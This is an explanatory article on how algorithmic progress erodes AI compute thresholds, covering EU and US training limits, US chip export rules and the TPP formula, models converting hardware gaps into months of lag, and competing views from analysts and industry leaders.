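# How quickly algorithmic progress erodes tiered compute thresholds

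## What compute thresholds restrict and what a one-generation lag is

A compute threshold is a level of computing power, set in a law or regulation, above which legal requirements apply. Governments have set thresholds for both hardware and the training of AI models. The United States requires companies to get a licence before selling chips above a certain speed to certain countries. A developer that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model takes on extra duties, such as testing it for dangerous abilities and reporting accidents. These thresholds stay fixed until officials change them, while training methods keep improving. Each year a developer can do more with the same chips and the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold restricts less than it did when officials chose it.

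Training a model means running data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs become useful. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

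The article's case for regulating by compute is mostly practical. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and regulators can check it afterwards. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Compute also roughly tracks ability. More compute steadily lowers a model's prediction error, although specific skills emerge less predictably. The article acknowledges that better algorithms can reduce the compute an advanced model needs, so it treats a threshold as a first filter that needs a procedure for updating it.

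### Limits on training runs

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, guard it against theft and report serious incidents.

US rules use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above it. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the order contained the first compute threshold anywhere. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53, a California law signed in 2025, uses 10^26.

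These numbers mean little without a rule for which compute to count, and there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, varied dataset. The EU AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A model pretrained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore exceed the EU threshold even though its pretraining compute alone is below it.

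The 10^26 figure also appeared in export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It chose 10^26 because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so a lower threshold would have been useless. The rule also exempted any model less capable than the best openly published one, whatever its training compute, so the effective threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved. The government withdrew the framework four months after issuing it, before any developer had to comply.

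### How the rules measure a chip

US export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of neural-network arithmetic, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 reflects the industry's convention of counting that step as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number it multiplies, and shorter numbers make the arithmetic faster but less precise.

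Nvidia rates its A100, a data-centre chip launched in 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The A100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit whole numbers, which gives the same TPP. When a chip's results differ between number formats, the highest one counts. The formula excludes the doubled speeds that chipmakers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which many of the numbers are zero.

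Performance density, the second official measure, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic circuits, counting only those with modern, non-planar transistors. The A100's area is about 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes density as a stand-in for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs and factories get more operations out of the same area.

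### The chip limits from 2022 to 2026

Washington redrew its chip limits repeatedly between October 2022 and January 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued on October 7, came first. It required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip both scored 4,800 or more on what was essentially TPP and had links that could move 600 gigabytes per second or more to and from other chips. The A100, the best chip then in wide use, just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. A chip that failed either condition needed no licence under this rule, so Nvidia cut the links to 400 gigabytes per second, left the arithmetic unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to its next chip, the H100, and called that version the H800. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China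 even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

A year later the bureau closed that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), a press release of October 17, announced that the interconnect condition was gone, on the view that chips with slower links could train models nearly as well. From November 17, 2023, a data-centre chip needed a full licence if it had either

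- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The rule set lighter controls on somewhat weaker chips, requiring the exporter to notify the government and wait up to 25 days. These chips have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The rule also extended the controls to 43 more countries, by CSET's count, and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

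Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and, on a die of about 814 square millimetres, a density of about 2.9. Those figures are just under the thresholds of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density, so the chip falls outside every band in the rule.

The framework of January 2025 went further and sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could keep buying chips almost freely. The strict existing rules stayed in force for Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country was limited to a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies in those countries that passed a security review could hold much more, with each allowed up to 633 million TPP per country at the start of 2025 (roughly 40,000 H100s) and 5.06 billion by 2027 (roughly 320,000).

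Compliance with the AI Diffusion Rule was due on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Bureau objected that the rule burdened American companies and insulted dozens of friendly countries by giving them "second-tier status."

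The next change loosened the limits for China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its own memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the threshold is again just above a particular product. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and an independent US laboratory must test the chips before export. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker ships to US customers.

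Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's announcement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". They have changed, but on no schedule and in no steady direction. The main TPP threshold stayed at 4,800 from 2022 to 2026, through two new generations of chips, and officials then made chips with more than four times that TPP eligible for case-by-case review.

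### What a generation is worth

A chip generation is a family of products built on one basic design. Nvidia's generations include Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The table gives TPP, calculated from Nvidia's published speeds, and the two other quantities that US rules have used.

| Chip | Generation and year | TPP | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
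| A100 | Ampere, 2020 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 |
| H100 | Hopper, 2022 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H200 | Hopper, 2024 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| B200 | Blackwell, 2024 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |
| Rubin | Rubin, scheduled for late 2026 | 140,000 | 3,600 | 22,000 |
| *Made for China* | | | | |
| A800 | Ampere, 2022 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H800 | Hopper, 2023 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | Hopper, 2024 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |

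TPP rose by a factor of 3.2 from Ampere to Hopper and 2.3 from Hopper to Blackwell, so one generation has meant a roughly two- to threefold increase in TPP per chip.

Rubin's TPP is almost four times that of the B200, but much of the gain depends on using low-precision arithmetic. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin is about 1.8 times as fast as the B200 in 16-bit arithmetic and about 3.9 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, and TPP reflects only the larger gain. A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers gets an improvement slightly below the usual range for one generation, while one who has moved to 8 bits or fewer gets considerably more.

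A developer has a one-generation lag when the newest chips it can get are one generation behind those that leading developers use. The January 2026 rule comes close to making this lag official policy. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, place the H200 just below the Blackwell chips that remain off limits. They also cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, previously the best chip China could legally buy. The ratio of the two chips' TPP figures is 6.7. A Chinese developer who replaces H20s with H200s therefore gains far more per chip than an American developer gained by moving from Hopper to Blackwell.

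Officials also use "generation" more loosely, to describe the size of a whole computing cluster. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the 2025 allocations for security-reviewed companies at "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the largest training clusters, at a time when leading developers were making their clusters several times larger each year. Nvidia's chip generations, by contrast, have come about two years apart. A developer one chip generation behind uses hardware about two years older, but that gap alone doesn't determine how many months its models lag in quality.

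### Quality, quantity and erosion

A chip limit restricts the quality of each chip but does not by itself restrict how many chips a developer may own. Training compute is the speed of each chip multiplied by the number of chips and the time they run, so a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. A developer that wants to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and gets 40% of the rated 16-bit speed out of its chips, needs about 12,900 B200s, 29,300 H200s, 93,000 A100s or 195,000 H20s. Using slower chips takes more electricity and more buildings, and requires linking far more chips together, but all of these runs are possible in principle and no rule about TPP forbids them.

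CSET suggests that the 2023 rule covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 because the government feared that Chinese companies would buy more chips below the 4,800 line. Limits on quantity are rarer. The 2025 ration was one, but it was not especially tight, since 50,000 H100s under one owner could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The 2026 cap at half of US sales is looser. Tang and Tran report an estimate that it would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. Those chips would have about twenty times the combined TPP of the entire ration planned for a middle-tier country, or about as much as 440,000 B200s.

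A fixed compute threshold erodes as training methods improve. For illustration, if a capability first appears in a model trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the American threshold, and better methods halve the compute it needs each year, then after two years a developer can reach the same capability with 10^26 FLOP, without crossing the threshold. Those two years are the erosion time. After that, developers who train efficiently can avoid the duties that previously applied to anyone who built such a model.

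Algorithmic progress erodes a chip limit in the same way. The 29,300 H200s in the example would need to run for only 50 days after a year of such progress and 25 days after two. But the restricted developer's hardware disadvantage also grows, because the ceiling stays at 21,000 TPP while the leaders' chips improve. An H200 has a bit under half the TPP of a B200 and about a ninth of Rubin's, so a buyer limited to the H200 falls from one generation behind to two when the leaders move from the B200 to Rubin.

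## How a hardware gap converts into months of delay

The delay from a given hardware gap depends on how quickly leading developers add compute and how quickly training methods improve. A developer with a third of the leader's compute may be only a few months behind when both happen quickly, but can be years behind when both happen slowly.

Two formulas do the conversion, using four quantities:

- G, the compute gap: the leader's usable training compute divided by the restricted developer's, for the same budget
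- a, algorithmic progress: the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year
- s: the factor by which the leader's training compute grows each year
- d: the number of years the restricted developer takes to learn the leader's new methods

### Deriving the formulas

Take a fixed limit first. A leader reaches some capability using G times as much training compute as the limit allows. After one year, better methods have cut the requirement by a factor of a, and after t years by a^t. The capability fits under the limit once a^t equals G. Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives:

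Erosion time in years = ln(G) / ln(a)

Published forecasts use the same arithmetic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) takes a to be about 3 and calculates that a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The formula gives 2.1 years for that tenfold drop. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, assumes that the compute requirement halves every 8.4 months, so a is about 2.7. It projects that a capability that first takes 10^28 FLOP will take 10^26 FLOP after roughly five years, compared with 4.7 years from the formula.

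The follower's lag is a different quantity because both developers keep adding compute. Measuring it requires the concept of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods and data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates the concept with a line on a graph of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the line left, so the developer needs less compute for the same capability or gets more capability from the same compute.

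The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of s × a each year. L years ago it was therefore smaller than today's by a factor of (s × a)^L. The restricted developer has G times less training compute than the leader, and its methods are d years old, which makes them a^d times less efficient. It is where the leader was L years ago if

(s × a)^L = G × a^d

and taking logarithms again gives:

Follower's lag in years = [ln(G) + d × ln(a)] / ln(s × a)

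This holds only while both sides' training compute grows at the same rate, so that G stays constant. With d at zero, the lag is always shorter than the erosion time, because the follower gets more compute every year as well as better methods, while a developer under a fixed limit can improve only through better methods.

### A toy example

Suppose that G = 3, a = 3 and s = 4, which are round numbers chosen for illustration. Estimates of a vary widely, and Epoch AI's best guess is closer to 10, so the table repeats the calculation with a = 10.

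| Algorithmic progress (a) | Erosion time | Follower's lag, d = 0 | Follower's lag, d = half a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 5.3 months | 8.0 months |
| 10 | 5.7 months | 3.6 months | 7.3 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag without necessarily reducing the restricted developer's disadvantage. With d at zero, the leader has three times as much effective compute in both rows. Effective compute grows by about 23% a month when a is 3 and by about 36% a month when a is 10, so the follower covers the same threefold gap in fewer months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says of rivals who benefit equally from a new trick that "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap."

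In the last column, where the follower learns methods half a year late, tripling the speed of progress barely helps it, because the methods it is missing are then worth more. Half a year of progress is worth a factor of 1.7 when a is 3, and 3.2 when a is 10. In the second case, learning late sets the follower back slightly more than its shortage of compute does. With a gap below 2, faster progress would lengthen the lag in this example.

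In practice, d depends on how well leaders keep secrets. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that they keep them poorly. Rivals learn from published papers, from using the models and from hiring one another's researchers. But Epoch AI points out that a developer who understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. That delay alone raises the lag in the toy model from 5.3 months to 6.6.

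### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why efficiency gains can spread a capability widely without dislodging the leader. Their model has two steps:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given investment buys better performance, so large investors gain too.

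Pilz and colleagues describe three developers reaching a hypothetical "Capability X" at different times. A large investor reaches it first, a company with a moderate budget reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large investor has moved well past it. Erosion time measures the access effect for a developer whose training compute is fixed. The follower's lag persists because of the performance effect.

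Chip export controls act on f_h. A restricted buyer loses some or all of the hardware improvement but can still use better algorithms, as long as it can learn them.

The basic model assumes that everyone's investment stays constant, that everyone has equal access to efficiency gains, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop these assumptions. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others (GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million in 2023) and have become more secretive about their methods. Both changes widen their lead. Publishing a model's weights narrows it, since anyone can then use the model's capabilities without paying to train it.

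Followers can also catch up when performance has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gains the leader almost nothing on that task. A rule aimed at one particular danger is similar. If a model at a given level can help someone build a weapon, it matters little that the leader now has a better model. Pilz and colleagues describe the time between when a leader discovers a dangerous capability and when it spreads to malicious users as the period in which society can prepare. For a developer that stays under a compute limit, the erosion time is an estimate of that period.

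### One generation behind, or frozen on one chip

Suppose a new chip generation arrives every two years and triples the usable compute for the same budget. A developer that always buys the previous generation stays a factor of 3 behind in compute, and at the toy rates its lag stays at 5.3 months.

A developer stuck on one chip starts with a threefold hardware gap, which grows to ninefold and then 27-fold as new generations arrive. Each generation adds 5.3 months to the lag, bringing it to 10.6 months after two years and almost 16 after four. The developer still improves quickly, with effective compute growing about sevenfold a year, but the leader's grows twelvefold. A chip threshold has this effect on anyone who depends on imports if officials never raise it, while raising it with each new generation keeps the lag constant.

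Scharre estimated how much more a developer would pay for training if it could get no chips better than those of 2020 and made up the difference by buying more of them. It would pay nearly four times as much as the leader for the same training run in 2024, five times as much in 2025 and about ten times as much by 2027. A run costing $280 million on the newest chips in 2024 would cost this developer about $1 billion.

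Even so, Scharre expected such a developer to trail by only two to three years. That is close to the 2.3 years a tenfold gap would take to erode at his rate of algorithmic progress. The 2.3-year figure applies to a developer that cannot afford to keep up and waits for better methods to lower the price. If the developer's spending grew as fast as the leader's, its lag would be about 13 months at Scharre's growth rates. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI, though Chinese developers were never confined to the chips of 2020.

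Huawei cannot get the most advanced chipmaking equipment, and Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over it in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028. If the compute gap followed that ratio, the lag in the toy model would double in two years.

### Buying more of the older chip

The hardware gap, G, depends on whether the two developers have equal numbers of chips, equal budgets or equal energy supplies. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the 16-bit speed, price-performance and energy efficiency of leading chips. Dividing the newer or stronger chip's figure by the other chip's gives a different gap for each resource.

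| Equal amounts of | H100 against B200 | Ascend 910B against H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Dollars | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Electric power | 1.6 | 1.5 |

At the toy rates, a developer using H100s lags one using B200s by about 2 months if electricity limits both, 4 months if the number of chips does, and 5 months if money does. The 5-month figure is the least certain because it uses the H100's launch price and an estimated price for the B200. An older chip normally gets cheaper once its successor is on sale, which shortens the lag when money is the limit but not when electricity is.

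Huawei's 2022 Ascend 910B chip has well under half the H100's speed, but it cost about $16,000 against the H100's $44,000, so it gave the same speed per dollar. A buyer with enough money, electricity and supply could in principle have closed the compute gap by buying more chips, although Blablová and Rahman note that the 910B's slower memory and links make it less useful for large modern workloads.

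A restricted developer can therefore make up for worse chips by buying more of them. Matching the rated speed of 100,000 B200s takes about 227,000 H100s. At the same prices, the H100s cost about $10 billion instead of $3.5 billion, and they draw about 159 megawatts instead of 100. If the developer pays, G falls to 1 and only the delay in learning methods remains. The developer could also do this with Chinese chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that it might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs to match those 100,000 B200s.

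Huawei has already made this trade on a large scale. A data centre in Inner Mongolia, listed in Epoch AI's directory as *Huawei Horinger*, runs on Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. The same capacity in H100s would need roughly 97 megawatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s.

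These calculations assume that many slow chips work as well as a few fast ones. In practice, each added chip has to exchange data with the others, which uses up some of the speed it adds.

### What the formulas leave out

Equal budgets are the least realistic assumption. AI Futures Project estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and noted reports that those companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Because the formula uses logarithms, the delays from these two handicaps add up. At the toy rates, the higher price adds 2.3 months and the smaller budget adds 6.7. Attributing all nine months to export controls would overstate their effect almost fourfold.

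National totals can also mislead, because each model comes from one developer, not a whole country. The same essay put the American share of the world's advanced AI chips at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%, yet forecast a Chinese lag of only three to six months. In its scenario, China pools most of its chips in one project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. The relevant gap is therefore the one between the two projects, which is at most twofold, rather than the fivefold gap between the countries.

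The formulas also use a single rate of algorithmic progress for every capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, estimates the rate separately at different capability levels. The median is 16× per year, while one weighted average is about 60×. With rates that far apart, the same limit could erode in a few months for one capability and much more slowly for another.

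It is also unclear whether a is independent of s. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growth in compute, rather than the passage of time, may account for most of the measured progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats progress as the result of the compute that researchers use for experiments. If either is right, a developer short of compute may improve its methods more slowly than the leader, unless it can copy the leader's methods.

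The conversion also assumes that better methods and more compute are interchangeable at every level of capability. Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, violates this assumption. It can reproduce an existing capability with far less compute, but Epoch AI notes that it does not let a developer surpass the best existing models with the same compute. Distillation strengthens the access effect without a matching performance effect, so a rate of progress that includes distilled models is too high for forecasting the frontier.

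The follower's lag can differ from the time it would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The two are equal in the formula when d is zero, because a stays the same whatever the leader does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas spreading from the leader. When the leader halts, this source of progress shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, it would need 4.4 months.

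## Three views of how long thresholds hold

The formulas depend on a rate of progress and a compute gap, and people who argue about thresholds disagree about both. They also draw conflicting conclusions from the same events. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American models on some tasks. DeepSeek said training V3 cost about $6 million. Some analysts concluded that better methods soon make any limit on compute obsolete. Others saw the models as an ordinary step in a long decline in costs, which would leave whoever has the most chips ahead. A third group credited the export controls, which had pushed Chinese engineers to economise.

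### Limits expire quickly

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the language model company Cohere, called the American and European training thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main argument is that a model's abilities depend less each year on how much compute went into training it.

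Much of her evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly released models. Among models with at most 13 billion parameters, the best scores rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

Comparing parameter counts overstates the compute saving, because developers can train a small model on much more data. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), against 3.5 trillion for Falcon 180B. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, though it has about one twenty-second as many parameters. A fivefold reduction is still large for models released seven months apart.

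Hooker also objects that a model's training FLOP count leaves out much of what makes the model capable. A developer can let a finished model reason at length, generate many answers and keep the best, or search through documents. These techniques add little or nothing to the count, but she cites an estimate that they help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20 would.

Hooker also doesn't think governments can tell where to set a threshold. Executive Order 14110 had a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. One model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded it sixfold but didn't look clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with one that adjusts automatically each year. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* also recommends thresholds that change over time, and Hooker has since extended her doubts about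 scale in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Cohere has a commercial interest in this debate, and some of Hooker's examples of small models beating large ones are Cohere products.

Peter Barnett of MIRI shares the worry about erosion but wants much stricter compute limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers an international ban on training above a set amount of compute, with all large clusters of chips in monitored data centres. Algorithmic progress would force governments to keep lowering that limit, and would eventually let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

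Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. A dangerous capability that at first requires ten times the permitted compute would fit under the limit after 25 months at the low rate and 7 months at the high rate. His end point is a dangerous model trainable on a single consumer graphics card. Shrinking a training run from 100,000 chips to one chip of the same kind would take 10.5 years at the low rate and 2.8 years at the high rate.

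Distributed training, which spreads one run over many separate sites, could make the ban ineffective sooner, because each site might be small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett considers distributed training difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress almost impossible. He therefore thinks a ban lasting more than a few months would probably require restrictions on AI research as well.

Enforcement technology may arrive too late to help. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that chips with built-in meters for counting operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop. Getting enough of them into use would take another 4 years. Even at the slowest rate Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than 400-fold over those 5.5 to 8 years.

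In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) use this argument to criticize export controls. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. They point out that Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and another leading model, Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with the export rules. They also note that Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, running on Nvidia modules about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200.

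The Ukrainian models are weak evidence of erosion, because they never needed much compute and a 10^26 threshold would have missed them from the start. They show that a threshold covers only some dangers. Gupta and Reddie's political argument is more relevant to how long limits last. They argue that Washington never defined the harm its chip limits should prevent, so officials could loosen the limits for commercial reasons without having to show that the danger had passed. They cite the approval of H200 sales to China as an example.

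Supporters of compute rules concede much of this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours regulating through compute, accepts that better hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms it discusses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends thresholds as "one tool among many" and suggests effective compute as a promising alternative measure. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, the very best language models have consistently been those with the most training compute. If new dangers appear first in the best models, a threshold can still catch them early.

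### A compute advantage lasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* within days of R1's release, in response to the excitement about DeepSeek. The essay describes better methods as "compute multipliers", where a 2x multiplier gives the same result for half the cost. Leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. A more capable model is worth so much that they put the savings into training one rather than buying fewer chips, and their spending keeps rising.

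Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by a factor of about two in compute. A model of V3's quality could therefore cost an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier and still be on trend. He concluded that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its lower training cost was unsurprising.

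The $6 million also covers only one training run. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek had about 50,000 Hopper chips. Amodei valued them at roughly $1 billion and said DeepSeek's holdings were within a factor of two or three of those of the big American developers. If those figures are right, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence of what a developer can do when it is short of compute.

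DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to V3. The technique was new, and spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to compete. Amodei expected this to end quickly as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He also expected AI that surpasses almost all humans to require millions of chips. He argued that a smuggler might hide $1 billion of trade but could hardly hide $100 billion. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and gains from restrictions on it, though that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

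Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the study by Pilz and colleagues, thinks the best model is the wrong thing to measure. In his 2025 commentary for RAND, he predicted that China would match American models that year and argued that this mattered less than people thought. He compared chips to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or supply many customers. Developers use most of their compute for experiments and serving users, so a shortage limits how many ideas they can test and how many people and companies can use the results.

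*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), looks instead at how much compute a country can concentrate in one place. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but judged that China could already gather enough chips to match the largest American training cluster, then about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected concentrating chips to stop working for China only when a single frontier model needs millions of them, perhaps by 2030.

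The analysts' totals for national compute differ considerably. By CSIS's figures, the United States has a threefold lead in the number of chips, before adjusting for quality. Heim puts the lead in computing capacity at roughly tenfold, but a chart in the same commentary shows the countries with 77% and 12% of the total, which implies about sixfold.

The gap in new chips is even larger. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia's best chip had about five times the TPP of Huawei's best, and the plans implied that it would have 17 times as much by late 2027. McGuire estimated that even if Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027, its total output of computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

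Low-precision arithmetic accounts for part of Nvidia's growing lead in TPP, but it can't explain why Huawei's chip for 2026 has a lower planned TPP than the Ascend 910C it already sells.

### Where the two arguments talk past each other

Hooker and Barnett are mostly concerned with erosion time, and Amodei and McGuire with the follower's lag. One example can support both sides. Suppose methods improve fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed, and the leader's training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the rate McGuire gives for frontier models since 2018. A capability that initially requires ten times the compute a fixed limit allows will fit under the limit after 20 months. By then the limited developer has matched the leader's old model, but the leader's effective compute has grown more than 100-fold, so the limited developer's disadvantage has grown from tenfold to more than 100-fold.

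The purpose of a rule determines which of these results matters. A safety rule fails once a dangerous model can be trained with less compute than the threshold, however far ahead the leader has moved. Export controls are meant to keep one country ahead of another, and they can still do so long after the restricted country has reached every capability the leader had when the controls began.

Erosion alone therefore doesn't show that export controls are useless. Gupta and Reddie come close to assuming that it does when they treat DeepSeek-R1 as evidence against the chip limits. The model shows that a restricted developer can reach a high level of capability, but Gupta and Reddie would also have to show that the developer isn't falling further behind. The leaders' continuing advantage also doesn't show that a 10^26 threshold still catches dangerous models.

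Leading developers' advantage can sometimes make up for the erosion of a threshold. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with better models could use them to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit the flaws. They doubt this would work as well in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design.

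### Denial defeats itself

Some critics, most prominently Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that chip limits strengthen the developers and chipmakers they are meant to hold back. Arab News' *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’* (2025) quotes him saying that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, as customers turned to local suppliers.

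Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. It had just written down $5.5 billion of inventory after Washington began requiring licences for sales to China (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*).

Huang also worries about software. In an April 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a DeepSeek model appearing first on Huawei chips would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". Patel asked why, given that DeepSeek's models can run on anyone's chips. Huang answered that DeepSeek might start designing its models around Huawei's hardware, which would put American suppliers at a disadvantage.

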